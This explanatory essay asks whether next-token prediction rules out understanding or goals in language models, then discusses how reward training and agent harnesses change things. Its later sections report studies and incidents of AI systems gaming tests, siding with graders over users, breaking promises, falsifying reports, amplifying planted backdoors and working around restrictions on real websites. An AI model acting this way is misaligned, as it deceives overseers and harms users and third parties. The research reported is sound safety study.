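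Bender's article also explains how responsibility gets lost in practice. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum pointed to four causes: many people are involved in any piece of software, makers disclaim liability in their licenses, bugs are generally accepted as normal, and people habitually blame the computer. The wrong person can also be held responsible. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls the safety driver in a self-driving car a "moral crumple zone" because the driver takes the blame for a failure and so protects the company that designed the system.

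In a February 2026 lecture, Bender turned the warning into questions that anyone can ask: does the input contain enough information to produce an accurate output, and who benefits from assuming that the output is accurate? In June her newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, reported that Seattle's emergency line was using AI to process calls, and raised the question of whether a language model would decide who needed an ambulance. Her first question is useful here because a written transcript can leave out how a caller is breathing, and a language model can't recover that from the words alone.

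Bender does not think that language models are useless. In posts from early 2026, she complained that the writer Cory Doctorow had misrepresented what critics like her do, and that lumping all uses of language models together hides the real issues. Her example of a good use was automatic transcription built by and for Māori people, which includes a language model.

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* calls this the most philosophically sophisticated version of the parrot claim and concedes that engineering cannot refute it. The essay adds that the claim is about social standing, so it can show that a model does not have the role of someone who answers for what they say, but not that the model reasons badly. That limit hardly matters for Diella, since reasoning well would not make a minister accountable.

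The two conclusions have opposite implications for monitoring AI agents. Someone who thinks a parrot cannot get out of control has little reason to watch an agent closely, while someone who would not trust a parrot with decisions has more reason to watch it every time it gains access to another system. The second person may end up asking for the same limits as someone who fears losing control, but the two would still disagree about the remedy. Sanders wants a pause and an international treaty, while Bender, Hanna and Maréchal want to hold the people who build and deploy the systems responsible for them.

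### The quarrel of 2026

In his February 2026 Transformer article, the journalist Dan Kagan-Kans accused the political left of combining the two conclusions into a third, that AI is fake and will go away. He quoted The Nation, The New Republic and other left-leaning magazines describing chatbots as word predictors, along with Doctorow's remark that AI is "just a word guessing program". Kagan-Kans compared this to the old climate argument that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04 percent of the atmosphere, which sounds harmless until one learns how the gas absorbs heat. In both cases, he wrote, people mistake a description of a mechanism for proof that its effects are small.

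Kagan-Kans treated Bender more carefully than he treated her followers. She and Alexander Koller had written in 2020 that a model trained only on the form of language cannot "in principle" learn meaning. Kagan-Kans took "in principle" to mean that no improvement in the models could count against this claim. He thinks she knows she is defending a philosophical position, while people who repeat it third-hand believe they are reporting what the software can do.

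The article is less fair about harm. Doctorow and Bender both expect employers to use AI against workers, and Kagan-Kans called the resulting picture "practically Cubist", since the left seems to think that bosses will replace people with something that cannot do the job. These beliefs are compatible, because firms often accept a worse service if it costs less. In a Carnegie Endowment interview with the technology writer Brian Merchant, Jon Bateman raised the better question of how long firms would accept it, which depends a great deal on what AI can do. He suggested that if companies are mainly using AI as an excuse for layoffs, and the technology then fails, the problem might end fairly quickly on its own.

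Merchant replied to Kagan-Kans in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He pointed to polls in which Americans were more worried than enthusiastic about AI, to local campaigns against data centers, and to the actors and screenwriters who struck in 2023 partly over its use. This is good evidence that the left has influence, but it does not show that left-wing magazines describe the technology correctly. Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, mostly sided with Kagan-Kans and told progressives to make their position consistent. Jutel (2026), in *Left-Bashing in the AI Bubble*, defended the left and called the industry "a monstrous waste of money and resources". One column from the same spring counts against the idea that belittling AI makes people passive. Lewis (2026), in *I have always seen myself as ‘progressive’*, mocked Anthropic's product as a "predictive text model" but also said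 it was time to hit the brakes.

In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) tried to answer Kagan-Kans without denying that the technology had improved. He wrote that the parrot description still holds and that agents stack many parrots into a flock. Agents write code and rewrite it until it runs, so users see fewer obvious failures, and the remaining mistakes become harder to find. He imagined a household finance calculator that works for the single man who commissioned it but leaves a single mother with overdraft fees. He also imagined a small town's new program for scheduling rubbish collection, which sends every request to a file that it deletes each night. In both examples, the danger comes from errors that pile up unseen in a system that is difficult to interrupt or audit, rather than from a machine with a will of its own. Marcus fears something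 close to this.

Salvaggio overstates one technical point when he says that eliminating false statements from language models is mathematically impossible. He links to a 2025 paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, but according to that paper, a model can avoid such errors by declining to answer when it is unsure.

He had meant the article partly as a defense of Bender, but she did not take it that way. He later recounted on Cybernetic Forests that she wrote she had at first stopped reading after its opening sentence, "AI technology is advancing", because so many bad papers start like that. When she read on, she asked what he meant by "AI", how he was measuring the advance, and whom he was arguing with. She also suspected him of implying that the parrot paper had denied something the models can do, and asked, "what do you think they can do?" He made only a modest claim in reply, that they generate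 text, code or images and sometimes give people what they asked for. He ended up unable to tell where he and Bender disagreed.

Salvaggio and Bender disagreed about whether to keep using the phrase "stochastic parrots". Salvaggio had defended it to a room of agent designers in San Francisco and concluded that many people stop listening once they hear it. Bender thought that the hostility had something to do with misogyny, since four women wrote the paper, and asked him to consider the privilege that let him walk away from it. Salvaggio agreed about the misogyny but still wanted other metaphors. The blogger segyges goes further in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, sharing many of the paper's ethical concerns but rejecting its central claim. segyges thinks that the claim is wrong and "hamstrings AI ethics as a field", because anyone who says that language models are never useful loses credibility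 with people who have tried one.

In July, *Contra Literacy-Laundering* (Ray and Guest, 2026) defended the metaphor but criticized how both sides were using it. Ray and Guest write that some critics say "parrot" only to puncture hype, while others revise their criticism whenever the models improve. They would rather ask "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost". They argue that the metaphor, used with "mechanistic precision", identifies what people give up when they delegate thinking to a system that matches statistical patterns, and who is harmed. They are especially concerned with students, and with mental and caring work that women have traditionally done.

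Like Salvaggio, Ray and Guest say that the serious criticisms never depended on the models being useless. This is true of the criticisms about carbon emissions, exploited data workers and students who never learn to write an essay, but the danger of losing control of an AI agent depends directly on what the agent can do before somebody stops it.

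## Does next-word prediction rule out understanding or goals?

People often go from "it predicts the next word" to "it understands nothing and wants nothing" without stating the steps in between. Written out, the argument runs:

1. A language model learns by predicting the next token of existing text.
2. So all the finished model does is predict tokens.
3. Something that only predicts tokens understands nothing and has no goals.
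4. So a language model understands nothing and has no goals.

The problem is that line 2 can be read in two ways. It may mean that the model's output is always a list of probabilities for the next token. That is true, but it doesn't support line 3, since a system could use any amount of knowledge to work out those probabilities. Line 2 may instead mean that the model only matches word patterns internally. Line 3 is then plausible, but line 2 no longer follows from line 1, because the training task doesn't determine how the network performs it.

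A better deflationary argument skips line 2 altogether. It claims that text lacks something a learner would need in order to understand it.

### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. They define *form* as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. *Meaning* is the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to get across with it, and understanding is getting from the expression to the intent. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that somebody wants open. Text supplies only the expressions, and Bender and Koller argue that no amount of it reveals which intents belong with them.

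Their illustration has two English speakers, A and B, living on separate desert islands and exchanging messages over an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen either island, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. It replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to answer similar messages that way. This satisfies A, who has supplied all the meaning herself. Then a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to tell her.

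Bender and Koller argue that eavesdropping for longer would not help the octopus, because people keep having new things to communicate and it would need to memorize infinitely many replies. They likewise argue that a model that has read all the Java code on GitHub, but has never seen a program run, cannot learn what running one does.

Bender and Koller expected a system trained only on form to fail a sensitive enough test, and the models of the time did fail. When they gave GPT-2 A's plea for help with the bear, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears and can usually work out what a short program will print. This doesn't refute the principle, which covers only systems trained purely to predict strings. Bender and Koller also allow that some text carries more than form. For example, code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify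 what a program should return for a given input. They accept that a learner could learn the meaning of Java from these tests if its developers had equipped it to recognize them. But the web is full of such pairings, and exploiting them lowers a network's loss whether or not anyone equipped it to do so. The principle could therefore be correct but not apply to any chatbot that people use.

Whether the argument is sound depends on a theory of meaning, and *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes several that count against it. On Saul Kripke's account, a name refers to someone through a chain of speakers going back to whoever first gave the name, so a person who knows almost nothing about Aristotle can still talk about him. Human writing belongs to such chains, so a model's words might inherit their reference. However, Kripke also required each speaker to intend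 to use the name as others do, and philosophers dispute whether a model can. Another tradition locates meaning in a concept's relations to other concepts. People understand "perpetual motion machine" even though it refers to nothing that exists, and text is rich in evidence about relations between concepts. In Ned Block's version of this theory, concepts also link perception with action, but a model that handles only text neither perceives nor acts in any ordinary sense.

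The octopus thought experiment is therefore a good reason to think that text leaves something out, but a much weaker basis for predicting which tasks a model will fail.

### From the training task to the inner workings

The four-line argument is an example of what Millière and Buckner call the *redescription fallacy*, which is to conclude that a model cannot do something, such as reason, because it was trained to predict tokens. They object that the argument ignores a chatbot's later training and mistakes a system's training objective for a complete description of what the system does.

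A small network trained on the board game Othello shows why the training objective is a poor description of what a model learns. The network was trained only on lists of moves, to predict the next one. Researchers found that they could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered this activity to "flip" a square, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Although the network was never shown a board, tracking one helped it predict moves.

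A careful deflationist will answer that nobody meant the inference as a proof. Training keeps whatever lowers the loss, and shallow tricks often do, so it is sensible to expect shallow tricks until somebody shows otherwise. Later studies of the Othello network give this reply some support. They found that the network tracks the board with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules, some of them in conflict, which together usually give the right answer, rather than with a single consistent procedure. Millière and Buckner also accept that facts about an untrained network can settle some questions in advance, since theorists can prove that a given design cannot perform certain computations. But nobody could have known from the training task alone that the Othello network would have a map of the board, or that the map would depend on such a mix of rules.

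### Arguing from failures and from origins

Deflationists have two other ways to explain away the appearance of a mind, and *Deflating Deflationism*, by Alex Grzankowski, Geoff Keeling, Henry Shevlin and Winnie Street, examines both. (Keeling and Street work at Google, which sells language models.)

The *robustness strategy* starts from a model's failures. If a model has some ability, it should succeed at every kind of task for which that ability is enough. If it fails at one kind, the ability becomes a less convincing explanation of its successes elsewhere. A tutor would reason the same way about a student who gets full marks on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but does no better than chance on everyone else's.

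*Deflating Deflationism* replies that failures can have causes other than an inability to reason. Language models often miscounted the r's in "strawberry", but they receive the word as a few tokens rather than separate letters, so the error is more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. In a well-known riddle, a surgeon says "I can't operate – that boy is my son!", and the answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models kept giving this answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother was dead. People make similar mistakes. Many say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes from this that they can't reason.

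The deflationist's best answer is that if every failure counts as a slip and every success as proof of ability, no result could count against the model. A human making the same error also doesn't show that the same process produced it. That seems right, and it turns the dispute into one about patterns of failure, which experimenters can settle by using new problems and changing only details that shouldn't matter. It also means the deflationist's argument weakens whenever a new model stops making the old mistakes.

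The *etiological strategy* is based on where the behavior came from. In one version, mental explanations are superfluous because next-token prediction already accounts for everything the model writes. *Deflating Deflationism* points out that this works only if the two explanations compete and the deflationary one is better. "It predicted the next token" hardly competes with "it did the sum" when the text so far is "2 + 2 =", since predicting that token is arithmetic. Nor is the deflationary explanation clearly better, because it fits any output and so can't be used to predict which problems a model will get right, whereas "it can add" leads to predictions that might turn out false.

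A deflationist can reply that language models are a special case. People with beliefs wrote the training text, so a good imitation of it will sound like someone with beliefs whether or not the model has any. Sounding that way is therefore weak evidence of belief. *Deflating Deflationism* grants this about conscious experience. A model trained on people's descriptions of pain will produce similar descriptions, and we need not suppose that it feels pain. It is reasonable to extend this point to beliefs but much harder to extend it to abilities, because a system that imitates addition well enough to correctly solve sums it has never seen is adding correctly.

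The other version of the argument holds that a model cannot have a mind because of how it was made. Bender and colleagues argued this way in 2021 when they denied that language models have communicative intent. *Deflating Deflationism* answers that cognitive science is too young to establish how a mind must come about. It adds that training on people's ratings may well give a model some representation of the reader, as Salvaggio also thinks.

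Lin made the deflationist's case in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (2024), two years before his more generous article on misconceptions about language models. He argued that someone who gives a chatbot the words "Mao Zedong was" is asking which words are likely to come next, not asking for an opinion. Without later training on human feedback, a model trained only on simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, might well continue the sentence more favorably than one trained only on traditional Chinese. What people read shapes their opinions of Mao too, so this example is weaker evidence than it looks that models lack opinions. Lin's observation that trivial changes of wording can change a model's answer is stronger evidence, because a person with a settled view doesn't drop it when somebody rephrases the question. Lin also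 listed mathematical reasoning among the things that language models could not truly replicate. That claim has not held up well, and Millière and Buckner now cite models that solve competition problems requiring valid step-by-step proofs.

### A chess program at three levels

The idea that two explanations of the same behavior can both be true owes much to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who from the early 1970s distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The *physical stance* uses the thing's material and the laws of nature. The *design stance* relies on the assumption that it will work as designed, as when people set an alarm clock without knowing what is inside. The *intentional stance* involves treating it as a rational agent and predicting that it will do what it ought to do given its beliefs and desires.

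Dennett's favorite example was a chess computer. An engineer taking the physical stance could in principle predict its next move from the voltages in its chips, but the calculation would be hopelessly long. A programmer taking the design stance could follow the program's arithmetic. Suppose the program counts a knight as 3 and a queen as 9, and its opponent offers a knight as bait. Taking the knight gains 3 but loses the queen two moves later, for a total of −6. A quiet move scores 0, which is higher, so the program leaves the knight alone. The opponent, without knowing these numbers, can take the intentional stance, think "it wants to keep its queen and it has seen the trap", and make the same prediction in a second.

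A game-playing program that only does arithmetic can still win, so the arithmetic is no reason to expect weak play. The program avoids traps by doing arithmetic, which means both descriptions of it can be true. Similarly, we can explain how a runner's muscles move her and also say that she is trying to catch a bus.

Accounts at different levels can still conflict. Many chess programs play their opening moves from a stored list, so "it looked the move up" competes with "it worked the move out". An opponent can find out which is true by playing an unusual move that isn't on the list. Similarly, the deflationary claim that a language model has memorized its answers is a claim about design that could be true and would change what one should expect on unfamiliar problems. "It's only multiplying matrices" would not change those expectations, because a model multiplies matrices whether or not it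 has memorized its answers.

Critics think Dennett attributes beliefs too readily. *Deflating Deflationism* observes that on his view, even simple chatbots and chess computers might qualify as believers. One can avoid this by treating the chess computer's desire to win as a useful fiction, which predicts its moves equally well. The intentional stance works for chess programs because they consistently pursue one goal, but it is less reliable for a chatbot whose answers change with the phrasing of the question.

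### Looking inside for a plan

Researchers have begun to examine the computation inside language models directly. Rhyming couplets are well suited to this because the second line must both make sense and end on a rhyme. A model that considered only the next word would write most of the line before choosing a rhyme that fit.

In at least some poems, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, represents possible rhymes before it starts the line they would end. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They built a more readable stand-in for parts of the network out of *features*, units that often become active for one recognizable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before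 the model wrote the second line. The researchers then suppressed both features in the real model and added one for "green". This changed the odds of the final word, but only when they intervened at the line break.

Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model took intermediate steps to answer a factual question. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model also used a shortcut straight from the question to the answer alongside the two-step route, so "it reasons" and "it matches patterns" each partly described how it produced a single answer. Anthropic also reports that the model uses some of the same features in different languages, and that the shared proportion is more than twice as high as in a smaller model.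 Such sharing would be unlikely in a program that only tracked which words follow which.

These are selected successes, as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge. They found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined, and their method gave a satisfying account of roughly a quarter of the prompts they tried. In the other poems, the method may have missed such features, or the model may not have planned ahead.

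Studies from 2026 looked for the same kind of planning in models that anyone can download, and the results vary by model. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a feature that is active on words rhyming with "night". In couplets with that rhyme, the feature is also active at the line break after the first line, where a plan would be useful, but not after the second. A similar feature in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B is active on the rhyming words but not at line breaks.

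Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguished information present in a model from information the model uses. They trained a *probe*, a simple program that predicts the coming rhyme from the network's activity at the line break. It worked well on the largest models in all three families they studied. They then tried *patching*, replacing the activity at the line break with activity copied from a run on a couplet with a different rhyme. If the model relies on what is stored there, its second line should end on the copied rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B this happened in up to 63 percent of attempts, though with only five pairs of prompts the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 48 to 78 percent. In the largest Qwen and Llama models it almost never happened. Those models still relied on the last word of the first line and apparently did not use the information at the line break.

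| Model | Is the coming rhyme detectable at the line break? | Does changing the activity there change the rhyme? | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes, in about half the poems | Yes | Lindsey and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B | Yes | Yes | *What's the plan?* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No clear sign | No | *What's the plan?* |
| Gemma 3 27B | Yes | Yes, in up to 63% of attempts | Ma and Rui |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | Almost never | Ma and Rui |
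| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | Almost never | Ma and Rui |

A plan should also affect the words that lead up to the rhyme. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested this in Qwen3 models by altering the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line. In the larger models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, the second line then tended to end on the new rhyme, but the words before it did not lead up to that rhyme. When an unaltered model was given this second line without its last word, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 percent of the time. These models seem to settle on a rhyme early without choosing the preceding words to fit it.

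Together, the experiments refute the claim that a language model never computes anything beyond the next word. They don't weaken Bender and Koller's argument, because rhyme is a property of form, and the octopus in their thought experiment could have learned to rhyme. The experiments also provide little evidence about the kind of goals that would worry people. Keeping a word ready for eight tokens is very different from pursuing an objective for a day, and the open models in these studies are far smaller than today's leading systems. Ma and Rui warn, based on this kind of work, that if a model plans internally, tests of its output alone may underestimate how much it plans.

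### Are people parrots too?

A popular reply to the deflationists is that people are also prediction machines. Scott Alexander gives a careful version in Astral Codex Ten, calling the emphasis on next-token prediction "a confusion of levels". He argues that a person's brain predicts its next sensory input at the level where an AI predicts tokens, and that the AI, like the person, may be doing something richer at another level.

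If a low-level description were enough to rule out understanding, a description of neurons would rule it out in people. To avoid a double standard, a deflationist has to name some further difference between people and language models. Many can do so. Lin, for example, would mention that people have bodies, emotions and a life among other people.

The reply fails when it becomes a theory of human beings. In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) uses the title word for the biased belief that human thought works like a large language model. People who hold this belief infer that people think like models because models talk like people. The inference is invalid because similar output can come from quite different processes. Capraro accepts some comparisons, since people do predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned. The bias is to turn these partial similarities into a general account of the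 mind that leaves out the body, feelings, childhood and responsibility to others. The theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input does not support that account either, since many versions of it are about a body acting in the world and have little to do with generating text.

Capraro worries about the belief's practical effects. An employer who sees staff as producers of text may find it natural to replace them, and a doctor may focus on what patients say and neglect how they look. He presents these as hypotheses and says that there is no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is or what effects it has. He is still right that we can't infer from a model's fluent output that it thinks as people do, or from its different mechanism that it can't do what people do.

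### Does danger require understanding?

Even if deflationists are right that language models understand nothing, a system that reliably finds steps towards some result, and finds new ones when people get in its way, as a chess program does, is a problem for those people whether or not it has beliefs. "Goal" can be defined just as modestly. Millière and Buckner cite Patrick Butlin's proposal that a system is an agent if it can learn to select actions that help achieve a goal over several steps. Many AI agents arguably meet that standard, although Butlin thinks most of them lack desires, which would require a coherent set of goals acquired through learning. The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment has motives of its own but doesn't understand English, and it still cuts the cable two friends use to talk, impersonates one of them, and leaves the other without help when a bear attacks.

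The argument could fail if dangerous behavior turns out to require understanding. Escaping human control would presumably mean handling a long series of unfamiliar situations while people tried to prevent it, and a system that relies on shallow patterns should fail in unfamiliar situations. On this view, the octopus could not scheme successfully for the same reason that it could not give useful advice about a bear attack. The view is reasonable, but it is a prediction about ability, and every long, unfamiliar task that an agent completes is evidence against it.

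Relying on behavior alone is also a problem, because nobody has yet seen the behavior that matters most. Two agents might both fetch a file whenever someone asks, though one has learned to get the file by any available means and the other has learned a fixed sequence of commands. If an administrator blocks the usual route, the first agent looks for a way around the block, while the second stalls or does something odd. Testers who had always left the route open would have recorded the same behavior from both.

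## What changes when a model is trained by reward and given tools?

When developers score an agent only on whether it fetches the right file, training favors looking for another way to get it if the usual one is blocked. Next-token training doesn't favor this, because the score depends on matching text that somebody already wrote.

### From matching text to earning reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and something scores them. For chatbots, the scorer was at first a second network, a *reward model*, which developers trained to predict which answers people would prefer. In mathematics and programming, an ordinary program can score an answer by comparing it with the known solution or running tests on the code. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats the two procedures as very similar and credits reward training on checkable tasks with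 large gains in reasoning and coding.

In a common method, the model answers each question several times. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Repeating this raises the *expected reward*, the average score weighted by how likely the model is to give each answer.

Developers often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, partly to keep the text readable. Training then aims to maximize:

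expected reward − β × drift

Drift here is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers the new model gives, and β sets how much each unit of it costs. The best possible result has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means that we calculate the right-hand side for every answer, then rescale the results to add up to 1. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the objective, so reward − β × log(new / old) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging this gives the formula.

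Take a model that has to repair a faulty program (the numbers are invented). With probability 0.98 it does honest work, which earns 0.3 because the code only partly runs. With probability 0.02 it takes a shortcut that satisfies the tests without repairing anything, which earns 1. With β at 0.1:

- Shortcut: 0.02 × exp(1 / 0.1) = 0.02 × 22,026 = 440.5
- Honest work: 0.98 × exp(0.3 / 0.1) = 0.98 × 20.09 = 19.7

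The shortcut's share is 440.5 out of 460.2, or about 96 percent. The next table checks that no other mixture does better.

| Probability of the shortcut | Expected reward | Penalty for drift | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (original model) | 0.314 | 0 | 0.314 |
| 50% | 0.650 | 0.127 | 0.523 |
| 95.7% (optimum) | 0.970 | 0.357 | 0.613 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.391 | 0.609 |

The outcome depends heavily on β. The model would end up taking the shortcut 40 percent of the time if β were 0.2, but only 4 percent of the time if β were 1. The model must also take the shortcut occasionally before training, because the formula multiplies that starting rate, and a rate of zero would stay at zero. Real training stops short of the optimum and learns only from answers the model produces, so the formula shows which way training pushes a model but poorly predicts where a particular model will end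 up.

Something close to this has happened in real models. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, planted in Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 a rare habit of consulting an outside source that an attacker controlled. Before reward training, the attack worked 0 to 0.2 percent of the time. Ordinary reward training raised that rate to between 40 and 98 percent on inputs like those in training, and to between 13 and 30 percent on other inputs, because the source gave correct answers and consulting it earned more reward than the models' own attempts did.

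### Traits that nobody rewarded

Reward training can also make unrewarded habits more common. Suppose half of the shortcut answers in the example contain the comment "quick fix", compared with one in a hundred of the honest ones. The share of all answers containing the comment rises from about 2 percent to about 48 percent during training, although comments don't affect the score.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that such changes follow the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. If a trait is a property of the answer itself, the change in its average level equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which training multiplied each answer's probability. They tested this on a small Qwen model answering four-option arithmetic questions, each with a hint about what someone else chose. Training rewarded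 only correct answers, whether or not they agreed with the hint. Models whose training hints were right at least half the time still followed almost every wrong hint in a later test.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, gives a more ambitious account in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research break the growth of a trait down into the separate training pressures behind it. Their framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many kinds of task. A trick that fools one test earns a reward only where that test appears, whereas working out what the scorer checks can earn a reward on any task. A simpler mathematical model in *Physics of RL* gives a similar result, in which reasoning about reward can dominate when training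 is varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start. This is uncomfortable for developers, who usually make training more varied when a model has learned narrow tricks.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, engineers add a program called a *harness*, which passes text to the model, carries out the commands in its output and adds the results to the text. Van Duijn and colleagues therefore describe an agentic model as a language model plus a harness.

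1. **Output.** The model writes a request to run the program's tests.
2. **Action.** The harness recognizes the request as a command and runs the tests.
3. **Result.** One test fails because the program has produced the date February 29, 2026, which does not exist. The harness adds the error message to the text.
4. **Next output.** The model continues the longer text, this time with a change to the code that handles leap years.

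The cycle repeats until the model writes that it has finished or the harness reaches a limit. Every output still continues the text so far, but that text now contains facts about the world that nobody had written down before the agent acted.

Behavior that is rare at each step can become likely over a long run. If an agent has a 1 percent chance of doing something it shouldn't at each step, and the steps are independent, it will do so at least once in 63 percent of 100-step runs. Reward training can also score a whole run as a single answer. An early step, such as searching for the tests before editing the code, then becomes more likely because of what it led to forty steps later.

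So "autocomplete" remains accurate about how the model produces text, but not about what its probabilities represent or what its output can do. (This is partly Margaret Mitchell's distinction between a model and the system around it, though reward training changes the model too.)

| Part of the description | Model trained only on text | Reward-trained model in an agent loop |
|---|---|---|
| It outputs a probability for every possible next token | True | True |
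| It writes one token at a time | True | True |
| Its probabilities estimate how existing text would continue | True | False |
| Its output has no effect until somebody reads it | True | False, because the harness carries out commands |

The reasoning that models write before answering illustrates the third row, since it sometimes turns into odd or seemingly nonsensical language. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) proves that training on example answers limits this drift, but training on checkable rewards does not. Koller also proves that limiting the drift limits the expected reward. A phone keyboard that stopped suggesting words people use would be broken, but a reward-trained model that writes this way may be getting better at its task.

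### Siding with the grader

A model that aims at what its users want is difficult to tell apart from one that aims at a high score, because both behave the same way as long as the scorer rewards what users want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two aims using four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken from different points in one run of reward training, without safety training. The researchers trained copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and manuals about a world in which OpenAI's automatic grader prefers one thing and somebody else prefers the opposite. They trained other copies on documents with the preferences swapped.

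Most of these preferences were trivial, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. The researchers made 36 copies of each version and ran them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions followed the grader's preference more when it conflicted with the preferences of users or OpenAI's leadership, or with European Union law (as a control). Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

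They then examined an important preference. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it could complete its coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Promises broken if the preferences are swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reward training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reward training | 87% | 9% |

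The late version's rate was already close to 87 percent before it learned from any of the documents, so the main change is the fall to 9 percent. Once it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, the late version mostly kept its promises, even though the same documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring a finished task. A developer who saw only the 9 percent might wrongly conclude that the model was reliably honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, produced the same pattern.

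Højmark and colleagues report a weakness in their method. When they tested it on models they had deliberately trained to please one party, it usually identified the right party. But for the model trained to please users, it pointed slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. They attribute this to that model's training, but it is safer to trust the increase in grader-following over o3's training more than its exact level at any one point.

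In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reward training, and did not find it. The two models differ in too many ways to show which difference explains the result, but it does show that reward training does not always produce a measurable tendency to side with the grader.

### Cheating in teams

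In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens when agents can see each other's work. The 17 preregistered experiments used 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

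Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's previous submissions, labeled as accepted or rejected. Ninety-four percent of agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

A deflationist could say that the agents cheated because language models continue patterns in the text they receive, and the record contained cheating. The experiments partly support this. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. Cheating also became less common once the example was gone. Within the same conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of agents without that history. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 percent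 cheated. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread from neighbor to neighbor on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

But pattern-copying doesn't explain all of the cheating. When Vaid left a cheat unchanged but added one line to the record saying that an audit had reversed its acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. Agents also cheated when they worked alone with an empty record and had nothing to copy. When their instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. The agents were responding to information about what would count as success, which is also what mattered in the o3 experiment.

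The models varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also limited cheating in the networks to 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent when those agents stayed silent.

### Actions on real websites

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use" that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

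These cases lack the control groups of a laboratory study, but the websites were real and nobody had set out to produce the result. In July, Anthropic had published case studies of agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabeling a transcript. Anthropic said it wanted to give developers concrete failures to measure and guard against.

Another set of incidents has a more mundane explanation. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, an outside partner's security tests told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but accidentally connected them to the open internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The models were doing the job the test had set them, on the basis of false information, rather than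 trying to escape.

### The skeptics' case

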